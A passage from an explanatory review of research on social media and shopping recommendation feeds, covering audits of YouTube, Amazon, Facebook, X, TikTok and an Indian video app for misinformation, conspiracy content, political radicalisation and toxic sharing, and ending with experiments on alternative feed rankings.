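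The demotion worked best on the subjects YouTube had named. Faddoul's team found few recommended videos about miracle cures, the flat earth or 9/11, and none promoting conspiracy theories about the new coronavirus. Videos about ancient aliens, religious prophecies and QAnon, a theory about a secret cabal in the US government, kept appearing. Ten channels' share of the conspiracy recommendations fell from more than a fifth to under 0.5%. The share from five others, most of which mixed conspiracy videos with legitimate ones, rose from under 0.5% to 25%.

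YouTube denied that extreme content was more engaging. Faddoul and colleagues doubted this, partly because Mark Zuckerberg had said that such content was more engaging on social media. They couldn't resolve the disagreement because they recorded what YouTube recommended, not how long people watched. They also collected recommendations without logging in, so they couldn't see what YouTube recommended to people with a history of watching conspiracy videos.

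#### Can debunking videos undo the pattern?

In March 2021, Tomlein and colleagues tested this with logged-in accounts. Each account watched 40 videos promoting one conspiracy theory, then 40 debunking it, watching each video for up to 30 minutes. The team repeated the process ten times for each of five theories and checked the top ten recommendations beside the videos.

| Share of recommendations | At the start | After 40 promoting videos | After 40 debunking videos |
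|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11: promoting | 14% | 43% | 13% |
| Vaccines: promoting | 2% | 13% | 0% |
| Vaccines: debunking | 12% | 9% | 37% |
| Flat earth: debunking | 19% | 16% | 48% |
| Chemtrails: debunking | 0% | 3% | 19% |

The chemtrails theory holds that aircraft trails contain chemicals sprayed on purpose. Videos promoting the theories made recommendations significantly worse only for 9/11 and vaccines. For moon-landing hoax theories, neither set of videos made a significant difference. An account's history hardly affected its search results, so the problem lay in the recommendations.

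Part of the recovery may occur because YouTube recommends videos similar to the one being watched. Srba, Moro and colleagues (2022) report in *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles*, a longer version of the study, that debunking recommendations jumped as soon as an account watched its first debunking video. They take this as a sign that YouTube's recommendations depend strongly on context. The jump also appeared on the home page for most topics, so similarity to the current video can't be the whole explanation.

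Two months after Tomlein's test, Schellingerhout, Beraldo and Marx (2023) got a more worrying result, described in *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms*. They had 20 new accounts watch 15 videos each and recorded the first 20 recommendations on each account's home page. Five accounts watched ordinary videos. The other 15 watched conspiracy videos, using different methods to choose them.

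| How the account chose conspiracy videos | Conspiracy recommendations compared with ordinary accounts |
|---|---|
| At random from a list | 3.8 times as many |
| Mostly from suggestions beside the current video | 4.8 times as many |
| Mostly from its own home page | 6.3 times as many |

The increase became clear after four to six videos. Among accounts that chose from their home pages, conspiracy videos soon made up about half of the recommendations. When the accounts switched to 15 ordinary videos, the share fell slowly and mostly stayed above the normal level.

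The two studies may disagree about recovery because their accounts watched different kinds of video. A video debunking a 9/11 conspiracy theory shares a topic with the videos that promote it, so YouTube may recommend debunking videos in their place. A random ordinary video is evidence of a second interest, but doesn't contradict the first. Tomlein's accounts also watched 40 debunking videos, compared with 15 ordinary ones in the other study. A convinced believer is unlikely to watch 40 videos that mock or refute the belief.

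Schellingerhout's figures probably include some harmless videos, because the team trained its software on channels that people had labelled as conspiratorial and gave every video its channel's label. With only five accounts per group, the differences between the three ways of choosing are uncertain, and only the gap between the first and last was statistically significant. The difference from ordinary accounts is much more certain.

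#### Did the 2019 change last?

To check for progress, Tomlein's team reused the topics and many of the videos from a mid-2019 audit by Hussein and colleagues. Overall, they found no significant improvement. Recommendations about the moon landing got better, while those about vaccines got worse.

The change for vaccines was largest in the first recommendation beside an anti-vaccine video. That recommendation debunked misinformation 77% of the time in 2019 but only 19% in 2021. Neutral videos replaced most of the debunking videos, rising from 22% to 70%, while videos promoting misinformation rose from 1% to 11%. Counting only videos that promote misinformation would therefore miss most of the change.

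The pandemic had brought many new vaccine videos in the meantime, and the 2021 accounts had watched twice as many anti-vaccine videos, so YouTube may not have made its ranking worse. YouTube search did better on claims of fraud in American elections. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) used real people's accounts to check what YouTube showed on the subject, and searches mostly returned videos that opposed the false claims.

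### What Amazon recommended

Shops have a similar problem when they recommend products like those a customer has viewed. Juneja and Mitra (2021) audited Amazon in *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*. Without logging in, they ran 48 vaccine-related searches a day for 15 days and sorted the results in five ways. About 10.5% of the results promoted health misinformation and 9% debunked it.

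The recommendations on product pages were more one-sided, with 13% promoting misinformation and 2% debunking it. Pages for misleading products led to the most misinformation, followed by pages for debunking products and then pages for neutral ones. A customer who looks at a book defending vaccines has shown an interest in the controversy, and Amazon's software may respond to that interest regardless of which side the book takes.

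Some of the search terms, such as "anti vaccine books", were requests for misinformation, but even the plain search "vaccine" produced results that leaned heavily towards it under at least one sorting option. Results leaned furthest towards misinformation when sorted by average customer review. People who buy an anti-vaccine book probably agree with it already, so its high rating may reflect their agreement more than its accuracy. Only sorting by newest arrivals favoured debunking products.

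Juneja and Mitra then spent a week building up histories on logged-in accounts. Accounts that clicked on misleading products got more misinformation on their home pages than accounts that clicked on neutral or debunking ones. Clicking on a product had a stronger effect than adding it to the basket. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't buy anything, so they couldn't test the effect of a purchase. *Investigating Misinformation in Online Marketplaces* (Hussein, 2020), another audit of Amazon, also found that home pages followed the slant of the items an account had interacted with, while search results did not.

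### False cures and supplements

The Amazon audit also gives a rough idea of how often people searching for vaccine information come across dubious remedies. Health and personal care products, mainly supplements, made up about a tenth of the misleading search results, or roughly one in a hundred of all results. Books and e-books made up nearly two-thirds of the misleading results. Juneja and Mitra counted a supplement as misleading if its description claimed to cure a disease without approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. They counted all medicines as neutral without checking their claims, so the true share of dubious remedies could be higher. People searching for a cancer cure may also see many more of them than people searching for vaccines.

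A single video promoting a false cure or a dangerous dare can do harm, but a person may need to watch months of videos before starting to believe in a secret world government.

Viewers who don't believe conspiracy videos could still lose money to the advertisers on them. *Conspiracy Brokers* (Ballard, 2022) collected 184,218 advertisements shown on YouTube and compared conspiracy channels with mainstream ones. Ads from well-known brands were about equally common on both, but ads that were probably predatory or deceptive were almost eleven times as common on conspiracy videos.

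In the same research, 53% of the conspiracy channels YouTube had barred from earning ad money linked to other sites where they could raise money, so cutting off a channel's ad income may not stop it. Demoting a video reduces its audience, but its creator can still profit from a small group of loyal viewers.

### Do corrections reach the people who saw the claim?

The YouTube and Amazon audits both found few corrections alongside vaccine misinformation. Displacing corrections in this way could make each false item more harmful.

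Feeds sometimes do show corrections to people who believe misinformation. On TikTok, accounts that posed as flat-earth believers received more debunking videos than accounts that had searched for debunking. But Pecher's team had programmed the believer accounts to skip anything that contradicted the belief. Many real believers might do the same, so a platform can put a correction in someone's feed without getting them to watch it.

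Reading both sides can change people's minds, as it seemed to in Secară and Opre's experiment on supplements, but few of the participants probably cared much about the subject.

Conspiracy theories are harder to correct. Faddoul and colleagues point out that believers can treat evidence against a theory as further proof of the plot, and that other media rarely discuss these theories. A football fan who sees one-sided videos about a club will hear the other side at work or in the newspaper, but someone who watches videos about a secret world government may never hear a direct answer. By this argument, displacement does more damage for conspiracy theories than for ordinary political opinions, although none of these audits tracked what viewers came to believe.

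### How many people see it?

An automated account that watches only conspiracy videos imitates a small minority of users. Studies that followed real people on YouTube for months found that their viewing of radical videos did not increase on average. It also correlated closely with what they viewed elsewhere on the web, which suggests that many of them had sought the videos out. The pattern is similar for extremist channels, as Popular Science reported in *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*.

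The audience for this content is concentrated in a motivated minority, which weakens the case that feeds convert ordinary viewers. But a feed could still do harm by continuing to recommend a theory to people who already half-believe it, and these may be the people it affects most. Schellingerhout and colleagues cite research in which conspiracy theories were more convincing to people with authoritarian right-wing views and to people in worse economic circumstances, so it is possible that feeds also match this content to the people most vulnerable to it.

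#### True stories with a bigger audience

Misleading content that isn't false can reach far beyond this minority. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, studied 13,206 vaccine-related links that people shared during the rollout of the COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. They defined a link's impact as its exposure multiplied by its persuasive effect:

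Impact = number of views × change in willingness to get vaccinated per view

To estimate the second part, they ran experiments with 18,725 people, then used ratings from members of the public and a statistical model to predict the effect of links they hadn't tested. According to VaccineNation, the best predictor of whether a story would discourage people from getting vaccinated was how strongly it implied that vaccines were dangerous.

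Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more persuasive than unflagged stories that raised doubts about vaccines, but relatively few people saw them. The unflagged stories had an estimated 46 times as much impact in total. Mainstream news outlets published most of these stories, which received hundreds of millions of views, according to ScienceAlert. Reports of rare deaths after vaccination were among the most viewed stories on Facebook.

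Less persuasive content can have more impact if enough people see it. For example, if one view of an unflagged story had a quarter of the effect of one view of a flagged post (a made-up figure), the unflagged stories would need 184 times as many views to have 46 times the impact. According to MIT Sloan's (2024) account of the research, the unflagged content was less persuasive but much more widely seen.

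An exploratory estimate from the project suggests that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the vaccine-sceptical content. Reaching that number took several steps, including converting the intentions people reported in experiments, shortly after reading, into vaccinations. Some readers would also have seen the same stories on television or in a newspaper.

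The comparison doesn't show that false posts are harmless, either. Facebook reduces the spread of posts that fact-checkers flag, so moderation may partly explain their small audience. The researchers also didn't separate the effect of Facebook's ranking from the effect of people sharing the stories. Facebook's ranking had rewarded shares and comments since 2018, which could have helped a frightening story spread further.

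The Facebook case doesn't depend on feeds becoming narrower. One alarming story in millions of varied feeds can change more decisions than a hundred false videos in the feed of someone who had already refused the vaccine. Making feeds less repetitive would do little to reduce this effect, and fact-checkers can't flag a true story as false. Facebook could show such stories to fewer people, but that would also slow the spread of real warnings. In April 2021, for example, American regulators paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine because of rare blood clots, and the first news reports about those clots were also true stories that made people more hesitant.

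## Do feeds make people politically more radical?

People who say feeds radicalise users can mean four things. A feed might show people more extreme material, make them dislike their political opponents more (affective polarisation), change their opinions, or make them more willing to support violence.

Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others. A student can watch a dozen white nationalist videos for an essay and come away disgusted. A voter can come to despise the other party without changing their views on taxes, and can change those views without becoming extreme. Very few people with extreme opinions ever hurt anyone. Exposure is the easiest of the four to measure, so for years the argument about YouTube was mostly about that.

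### YouTube's "rabbit hole"

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She argued that its recommender led viewers from ordinary political videos to more and more extreme ones. Critics called this path a rabbit hole. It involves drift towards more extreme videos as well as narrowing, whereas a filter bubble only has to narrow what viewers see to videos from their own side.

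The first audits produced evidence for both sides. Ribeiro and colleagues collected YouTube recommendations from 349 channels and comments by nearly 6 million users. People who commented on milder fringe channels were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" ones, as Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. YouTube also recommended alt-right channels to viewers of the milder fringe, but Ribeiro's team found no recommendations leading directly from mainstream news to the alt-right.

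*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports that Ledwich and Zaitsev examined 800 political channels and concluded that YouTube favoured mainstream and politically neutral content. Yet *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) cites the same study as showing that 16% of recommendation paths led from moderate to extreme channels. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a recommender can favour mainstream content overall and still lead some viewers to extreme channels.

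Haroon and colleagues objected that these audits used accounts with no viewing history, which gave YouTube nothing to personalise. They trained 100,000 automated browsers, each of which watched 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum for 30 seconds each. The team then recorded what YouTube put on the home page and followed the trail of "up next" videos. To place each video politically, they looked at the Twitter users who had shared it:

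Slant = (C − L) / (C + L)

C and L are the numbers of well-known conservatives and liberals those users followed. If they followed 30 conservatives and 10 liberals, the video scores 0.5 on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative).

Recommendations leaned towards each browser's own side and became more slanted along the trail, especially for right-leaning browsers. Liu and colleagues describe the increase in extremity as statistically significant but slight. The measure reflects who shares a video rather than what is in it, so a speech about farm subsidies and a call for race war would both score +1 if only conservatives shared them. Also, few people watch 100 political videos in a row.

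#### What real viewers watched

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) used a browser extension to record the videos 1,181 Americans opened and the recommendations YouTube showed them from July to December 2020. They used classifications by scholars and other experts to separate mainstream news channels from "alternative" and extremist ones. About 15% of participants watched something from an alternative channel, and 6% watched something from an extremist one. 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

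The researchers then defined a rabbit hole precisely, adding one condition at a time.

| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person didn't subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
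| The person didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

One visit in 10,000 met all four conditions, but 3% of participants made at least one such visit in about four months. If the same share held for all 260 million or so American adults, nearly 8 million would have followed such a recommendation. Only 1% of participants reached an extremist channel this way, and a single click doesn't radicalise anyone. Still, Chen and colleagues warn that even very low rates could expose many vulnerable people across YouTube's whole audience.

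Most of the audience for these channels already shared some of their attitudes. Participants who had expressed the most hostility towards women in a 2018 survey watched far more alternative videos than those who had expressed the least. The model's estimates were 383 minutes a week for the most hostile participants, with a plausible range of 76 to 1,933, and less than one minute for the least hostile. About half of the visits to alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube, such as through links on other social media. The recommender did match preferences once people arrived, as 41% of the recommendations beside extremist videos led to other extremist channels.

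The recommender therefore seems to have served an existing audience more than it brought in a new one, at least in 2020. YouTube had reduced recommendations of borderline videos in 2019. Someone the recommender led to an extremist channel in 2018 might have subscribed to it by 2020, and Chen and colleagues would then have counted them as a subscriber rather than as someone in a rabbit hole.

An earlier study by Hosseinmardi's team used the browsing histories of more than 300,000 people from 2016 to 2019. It also found a small, dedicated audience that often arrived through outside links. But according to Haroon and colleagues, about 40% of views of extreme videos in that study came from YouTube's home page or its recommendations beside other videos. That figure doesn't measure how many of those videos people would have found anyway.

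#### Bots that copied real people

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real Americans to estimate what people would have watched without choosing for themselves. Most of the 125 histories they selected came from people who watched far-right channels, a group that supplied only about 1% of the histories available.

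For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others stopped imitating the person and followed simple rules: one always took the first recommendation beside the video, one picked at random from those recommendations, and one picked at random from the home page. The researchers subtracted the partisanship of what a rule-following account watched from the partisanship of what the real person watched:

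Preference = partisanship of the person's own viewing − partisanship of viewing by rule

The difference was positive for all three rules, and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. It should have been negative if the recommender had been pulling people towards the extremes. The rule-following accounts also didn't drift towards more extreme videos as they went on.

In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations beside the videos almost disappeared within 30 moderate videos, whether the account had watched 30 or 120 videos before switching. They lasted longer on the home page, particularly for accounts with the longer history. The home pages of Schellingerhout's conspiracy accounts were also slow to recover.

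Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that the recommender, if anything, has a moderating effect. The result counts against the idea that YouTube leads passive viewers to the extremes, but it doesn't show that the recommender contributes nothing to extreme viewing. Suppose YouTube offers someone 30 videos, three of them far-right. An account that picks at random will choose a far-right video 10% of the time, while a committed partisan may choose one every time. By this measure the recommender is moderating, yet it could have supplied every far-right video the partisan watched. Years of earlier recommendations may also have shaped the person's preferences, and the method attributes any such influence to the person.

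#### Twenty minutes of slanted videos

None of these studies measured whether recommendations changed anyone's mind. To test this, Liu and colleagues built an imitation of YouTube, using real videos and recommendations collected from the site. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people, on gun control and the minimum wage.

In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about their views and came back a week later to watch up to five videos. After each one, they chose the next from four recommendations. Balanced recommendations included two videos from each side. Slanted recommendations included three from the same side as the video they had just watched and one from the other, which made them more slanted than YouTube's own. The fourth experiment tested for rabbit holes by assigning people to a sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme.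 Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the Computational Social Science Lab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their policy views, their dislike of opponents or their trust in the media. The first video, which the researchers assigned, did have some effect on people with moderate views.

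However, the two versions may have given people quite similar experiences. Because the slanted version based its recommendations on the latest video, a viewer who picked at random would soon choose something from the other side and then get mostly that side's videos. On average, this viewer would watch only about half a video more from the side they started on than a viewer of the balanced version. A determined partisan could choose their own side every time in either version. The experiments are good evidence against large, rapid effects on most viewers, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects from months of viewing or on a small, susceptible group.

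### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The strongest evidence that a feed can change political opinions comes from a much longer experiment on X. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, about 85% of whom said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

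The study switched the algorithm on for some of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, and off for some of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed. The table shows how each group that switched differed, in percentage points, from people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
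| Policy priorities match Republican ones | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Doesn't have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Follows any political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

Every effect in the first column is statistically significant except the last, which narrowly misses the usual threshold. None in the second column is significant. The 4.7-point change in priorities was a rise from 37.8% to 42.5%, as people gave more weight to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime.

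Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. That is a small change for one person, but notable for seven weeks of a different feed setting. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

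The experiment found a change in opinion, but neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with, how much they disliked the other side (affective polarisation), or their wellbeing. The change is doubtful evidence of radicalisation, because worrying more about inflation isn't extreme. The results on the Trump investigations come closer, because the effect was larger for the less widely held objections to them, which suggests that it was concentrated among his more loyal supporters.

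#### Why switching it off changed nothing

The two results seem to conflict, because seven weeks with the algorithm moved people to the right but seven weeks without it produced no shift back to the left. The group that switched it off was three times as large, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain the lack of a shift.

To answer this, Gauthier and colleagues examined what people saw and whom they followed. A browser extension saved the first 100 posts in each participant's chronological and algorithmic feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1% and the share from political activists from 21.5% to 27.3%. It cut the share from news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3%. The share of liberal posts rose only slightly, from 32% to 33%.

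People who were new to the algorithmic feed then began following some of the conservative activists it showed them. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so these new follows changed that feed too. By the end, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in those of people who never had. Someone who later switches the algorithm off will still see the activists they found through it. The 76% who started on the algorithmic feed had already had time to follow such accounts, and switching the algorithm off didn't lead them to unfollow anyone in particular.

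This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Only about 4 in 100 people followed a conservative account because of the switch, so many of those whose views changed may have kept opinions they formed while the algorithm was on. The experiment didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for anyone, so it didn't directly test whether the new opinions last. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also slightly older and better educated than those who stayed with the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for this, but they couldn't adjust for other possible differences between the groups, such as a desire for control.

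The results also come from one platform at one time. The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought Twitter, but about a year before he endorsed Trump. Earlier research found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content under its previous owners.

#### Meta's experiments in 2020

The X results change how we should interpret a larger set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and dislike of opponents did not measurably change. In related experiments, removing reshared posts or reducing posts from like-minded sources also had no detectable effect on attitudes.

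Meta's chronological-feed experiment only switched the algorithm off, for people who had used it for years. X's users didn't change their views when their algorithm was switched off either. If the main political effect comes when people first use an algorithmic feed, and lasts through the accounts they follow, the Meta experiment would have missed it. So Meta's results don't rule out a large political influence, though many people took them as evidence against one. Nobody has tested switching Facebook's algorithm on for people who weren't using it, so we don't know whether it had such an effect.

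Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism could explain why leaving a platform sometimes affects people's politics, since quitting removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking. People who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised. Deactivation before the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, though the result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

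The evidence on dislike of political opponents is more consistent. Dislike didn't change in the X experiment, in Meta's chronological-feed experiment or in the imitation of YouTube. Participants in the Milli audit did think less of their opponents, but they answered straight after reading the tweets. Experiments that re-rank posts specifically by their hostility have changed feelings towards opponents, so a feed can still affect them.

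### Hateful posts on an Indian app

A feed could also affect politics through what people share. In the experiment on an Indian video app, where some users got random posts instead of personalised ones, Kalra counted the "toxic" posts that people viewed and shared. Software rated how abusive each post's text was, and Kalra focused on attacks on India's Muslim minority.

Reports of this experiment's size differ. The November 2024 version of Kalra's paper gives 5 million users, while the March 2025 version and the notice for a talk by Kalra (2026), in *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, give 8 million. The main results come from a much smaller, though still very large, sample. To be sure of understanding the posts, Kalra analysed only active users of the platform's Hindi version, of whom 63,041 got random posts and 168,773 kept the usual ranking.

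| Users, grouped by earlier exposure | Toxic posts viewed in a month, usual ranking | With random posts |
|---|---|---|
| Average user | 19 | 14 |
| Fifth with the most exposure | 38 | 19 |
| Fifth with the least exposure | 10 | 13 |

Personalisation had shown more hateful posts to the people who responded to them and fewer to everyone else. Showing random posts instead halved exposure among the people who responded to hateful posts and slightly raised it among the rest, who did not share more toxic posts as a result.

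The average user viewed 27% fewer toxic posts but shared only 20% fewer, so people shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. Kalra puts this increase at 18%, but the drops in total views and shares imply only about 10%, perhaps because the 18% figure gives more weight to people who view few toxic posts.

Kalra interprets this as a sign that people's tastes are largely fixed and that they seek out what they like when the feed stops providing it. But searching can't explain much of the effect, because posts found through search made up a tiny fraction of shares. Another, less troubling explanation is that someone who likes to send friends two political posts a week will share a larger fraction of those they see when the feed offers ten than when it offers twenty, without becoming any keener on them.

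A survey of more than 8,000 users after the experiment found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups. Kalra could rule out differences of about 5 percentage points, but several effects on X were about that size, so the survey might have missed a similar one. The experiment also only removed personalisation from people who already had it. Users of this app rarely follow one another, so followed accounts can't explain why attitudes stayed the same, though they might explain it on X.

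### Right-wing posts for left-wing accounts

So far, the main question has been whether feeds give people too much of what they already like, but a European audit found feeds that often did the opposite. In *Algorithms and Democracy*, commissioned by the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, Räsänen, Lehtonen and colleagues (2026) ran 24 accounts posing as 18- to 24-year-olds on Instagram, TikTok and X in Finland, France and Romania. Each account first showed no particular interest in politics, then a broad interest, and finally an interest in only the left or only the right.

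The accounts saw 1,719 political posts. The researchers could classify 1,151 of them by political leaning: 58% were right-wing, 26% left-wing and 16% centrist. When accounts signalled an interest in the left, they still saw 182 right-wing posts, compared with 59 left-wing and 43 centrist ones. Right-wing posts made up 64% of the classified posts in these sessions, slightly more than the 58% in the audit as a whole.

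Preference matching can't produce this pattern, because a feed that followed the signals would have shown these accounts more left-wing posts. It looks more like the feed amplifies right-wing content for everyone. Gauthier and colleagues also found that X's algorithm in 2023 raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3%, even for Democrats. But the Sitra audit had no baseline feed, so it can't establish amplification. Räsänen and colleagues say it is unclear whether such imbalances come from the algorithms, what creators post or what other users like. The accounts had also followed parties from across the spectrum before showing a preference, so some of the posts may have come from those parties.

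The overall figures also combine very different results. Right-wing posts outnumbered left-wing ones in only seven of the twelve cases in which an account signalled left-wing interests, so a few very one-sided feeds account for much of the total. Romanian feeds were mostly centrist, and French feeds on X leaned left. On Instagram, 81% of classifiable posts in the first round, which covered all three countries, were right-wing, but a repeat in Finland alone found no right-wing posts. The political lean also varies by platform. Pecher's TikTok accounts, which watched videos from both sides of American politics in January 2026, got mostly left-wing or anti-Trump ones.

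In an accompanying survey of 3,063 young adults, 40% of those strongly on the left said that what they saw on social media matched their views very poorly, compared with 8% of those strongly on the right. Yet across the whole sample, slightly more people thought their feed leaned left (29%) than right (25%). The survey measured perceptions, and people may notice posts they disagree with more than posts they agree with.

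About two-thirds of the political posts were opinion or entertainment. Räsänen and colleagues say that these posts were often extremist but usually stayed just within the platforms' rules, and that most of the extremist content was far-right. Only 1% of the political posts were hate speech, and 4% were hostile speech, which degrades or insults a group without promoting hatred or violence against it. Extreme content could also appear suddenly, whereas a rabbit hole is supposed to be gradual. One Finnish Instagram account was shown no political posts in its first six sessions, but in the seventh its feed was full of far-right memes, many of them using Nazi characters from films. Nothing in the account's activity had obviously triggered the change.

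### Political violence

None of these experiments tested whether a feed makes people more likely to support or commit violence. Violence is so rare that an ordinary experiment couldn't detect even a large effect. Suppose one user in 100,000 commits a political attack each year and a certain feed doubles that risk. In a year-long trial with 2,500 people on each feed, the expected number of attacks would be 0.025 in one group and 0.05 in the other, so there would almost certainly be none in either. On a platform with 200 million users, the same feed would cause 2,000 extra attacks a year.

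The best evidence on violence therefore comes from whole populations. Müller and Schwarz, whose research Kalra cites, found that anti-immigrant hate crimes fell when outside events reduced people's use of social media. This suggests that social media can contribute to violence. But the events reduced people's use of messages, groups and followed accounts as well as ranked feeds, so we can't tell how much of the effect was due to the ranking.

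Platforms can recommend violent material without anyone acting on it. In February 2019 a Facebook researcher created an account to see what a user in Kerala, India, would see, and for three weeks accepted every recommendation to join a group, watch a video or visit a page. *In India, Facebook Struggles to Combat Misinformation and Hate Speech*, in The New York Times, reported that the account was soon full of hate speech, misinformation and celebrations of violence. Few people accept every recommendation, and the test measured only exposure.

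A feed could contribute to violence through sharing, even if it doesn't change most viewers' opinions. Users of the app that Kalra studied often pass posts on through WhatsApp, where a hateful rumour can reach people who have never used the app. Researchers have linked online misinformation in India to deadly attacks on Muslims. Users shared a fifth fewer toxic posts when their feeds weren't personalised, but the experiment couldn't show whether that prevented any attacks.

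## Can a different ranking reduce the harm?

The crudest remedy is to show people random posts. In Kalra's experiment in India, this reduced the sharing of toxic content, but people also spent about a third less time on the app. Few companies would accept that, so researchers and platforms have looked for changes that make a feed less harmful but keep it useful. A company can change what the ranking optimises for, how the feed mixes themes and viewpoints, how much control users have, or where particular items appear. The best experiments concern politics, so they are a weak guide to dieting or self-harm content.

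### Changing what the ranking aims for

A feed could rank posts by what users say they want instead of by predicted likes, as Milli's team did using users' ratings. It could also favour reliable sources, or posts that help readers get their facts right.

Jason Burton's team compared several aims in an experiment described in University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* ("SoMe" is short for social media). First, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, upvoted, downvoted or ignored 72 short argumentative posts on six topics, including religion and the regulation of social media. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on these topics, read a feed of three posts and stated their beliefs again. The researchers chose the posts in five ways:

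- at random
- by engagement, meaning the posts that drew the most reactions of any kind
- by personalised engagement, meaning posts that the reader's own political side approved of
- by bridging, meaning posts that both liberals and conservatives approved of
- by "intelligence", meaning posts expected to make the group's judgements more accurate.

Ranking by personalised engagement left people with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other method. Bridging brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases, and the intelligence ranking made people's factual judgements more accurate than random or engagement-based feeds did.

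People also rated the personalised feeds as more "insightful". A company that replaced likes with a survey question about insight could therefore favour the ranking that misled people most. Asking users what they value may help with content they regret seeing, but it does little to prevent false beliefs, because people who hold them don't know they are false.

These feeds were tiny, and the researchers measured beliefs straight afterwards. An intelligence ranking also requires a way to check which answers are right, which is feasible for a forecast once the outcome is known but much harder for a dispute about religion.

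### Five rankings during an election

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of alternative rankings. It tested five, of which expert judges picked three from researchers' entries to a competition and the organisers chose the other two. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension altered the feeds of 9,386 American adults on Facebook, X and Reddit. When someone opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to a server, which reordered them or added or replaced some posts. The comparison group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so any delay was the same for everyone.

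The table gives each ranking's effects relative to the platforms' own feeds. The first two columns of results are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Ranking | What it did | Dislike of political opponents | Quality of experiences | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
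| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy expectations about each party | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political range | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |

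Across all five rankings, an index of dislike of opponents fell by 0.03 standard deviations. One part of the index was the gap between how warmly people rated their own party's voters and the other party's, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. That gap shrank by about 1.5 degrees from an average of roughly 40, though this change narrowly missed statistical significance on its own. About half of the fall in the index seems to have come from people feeling less warmly towards their own side.

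Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the rankings undid about two and a half years of growth. That comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is. The gap varies between people with a standard deviation of 35 degrees, so a change of 1.5 degrees would be hard to notice in any one person.

The rankings had no detectable effect on wellbeing. The estimate was −0.003 standard deviations, with a plausible range of about −0.04 to +0.03. Even the top of that range is less than half the 0.09 that people gained by leaving Facebook for four weeks. News knowledge, empathy for opponents and support for partisan violence didn't change significantly, but trust in other people rose slightly.

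#### What it cost users and platforms

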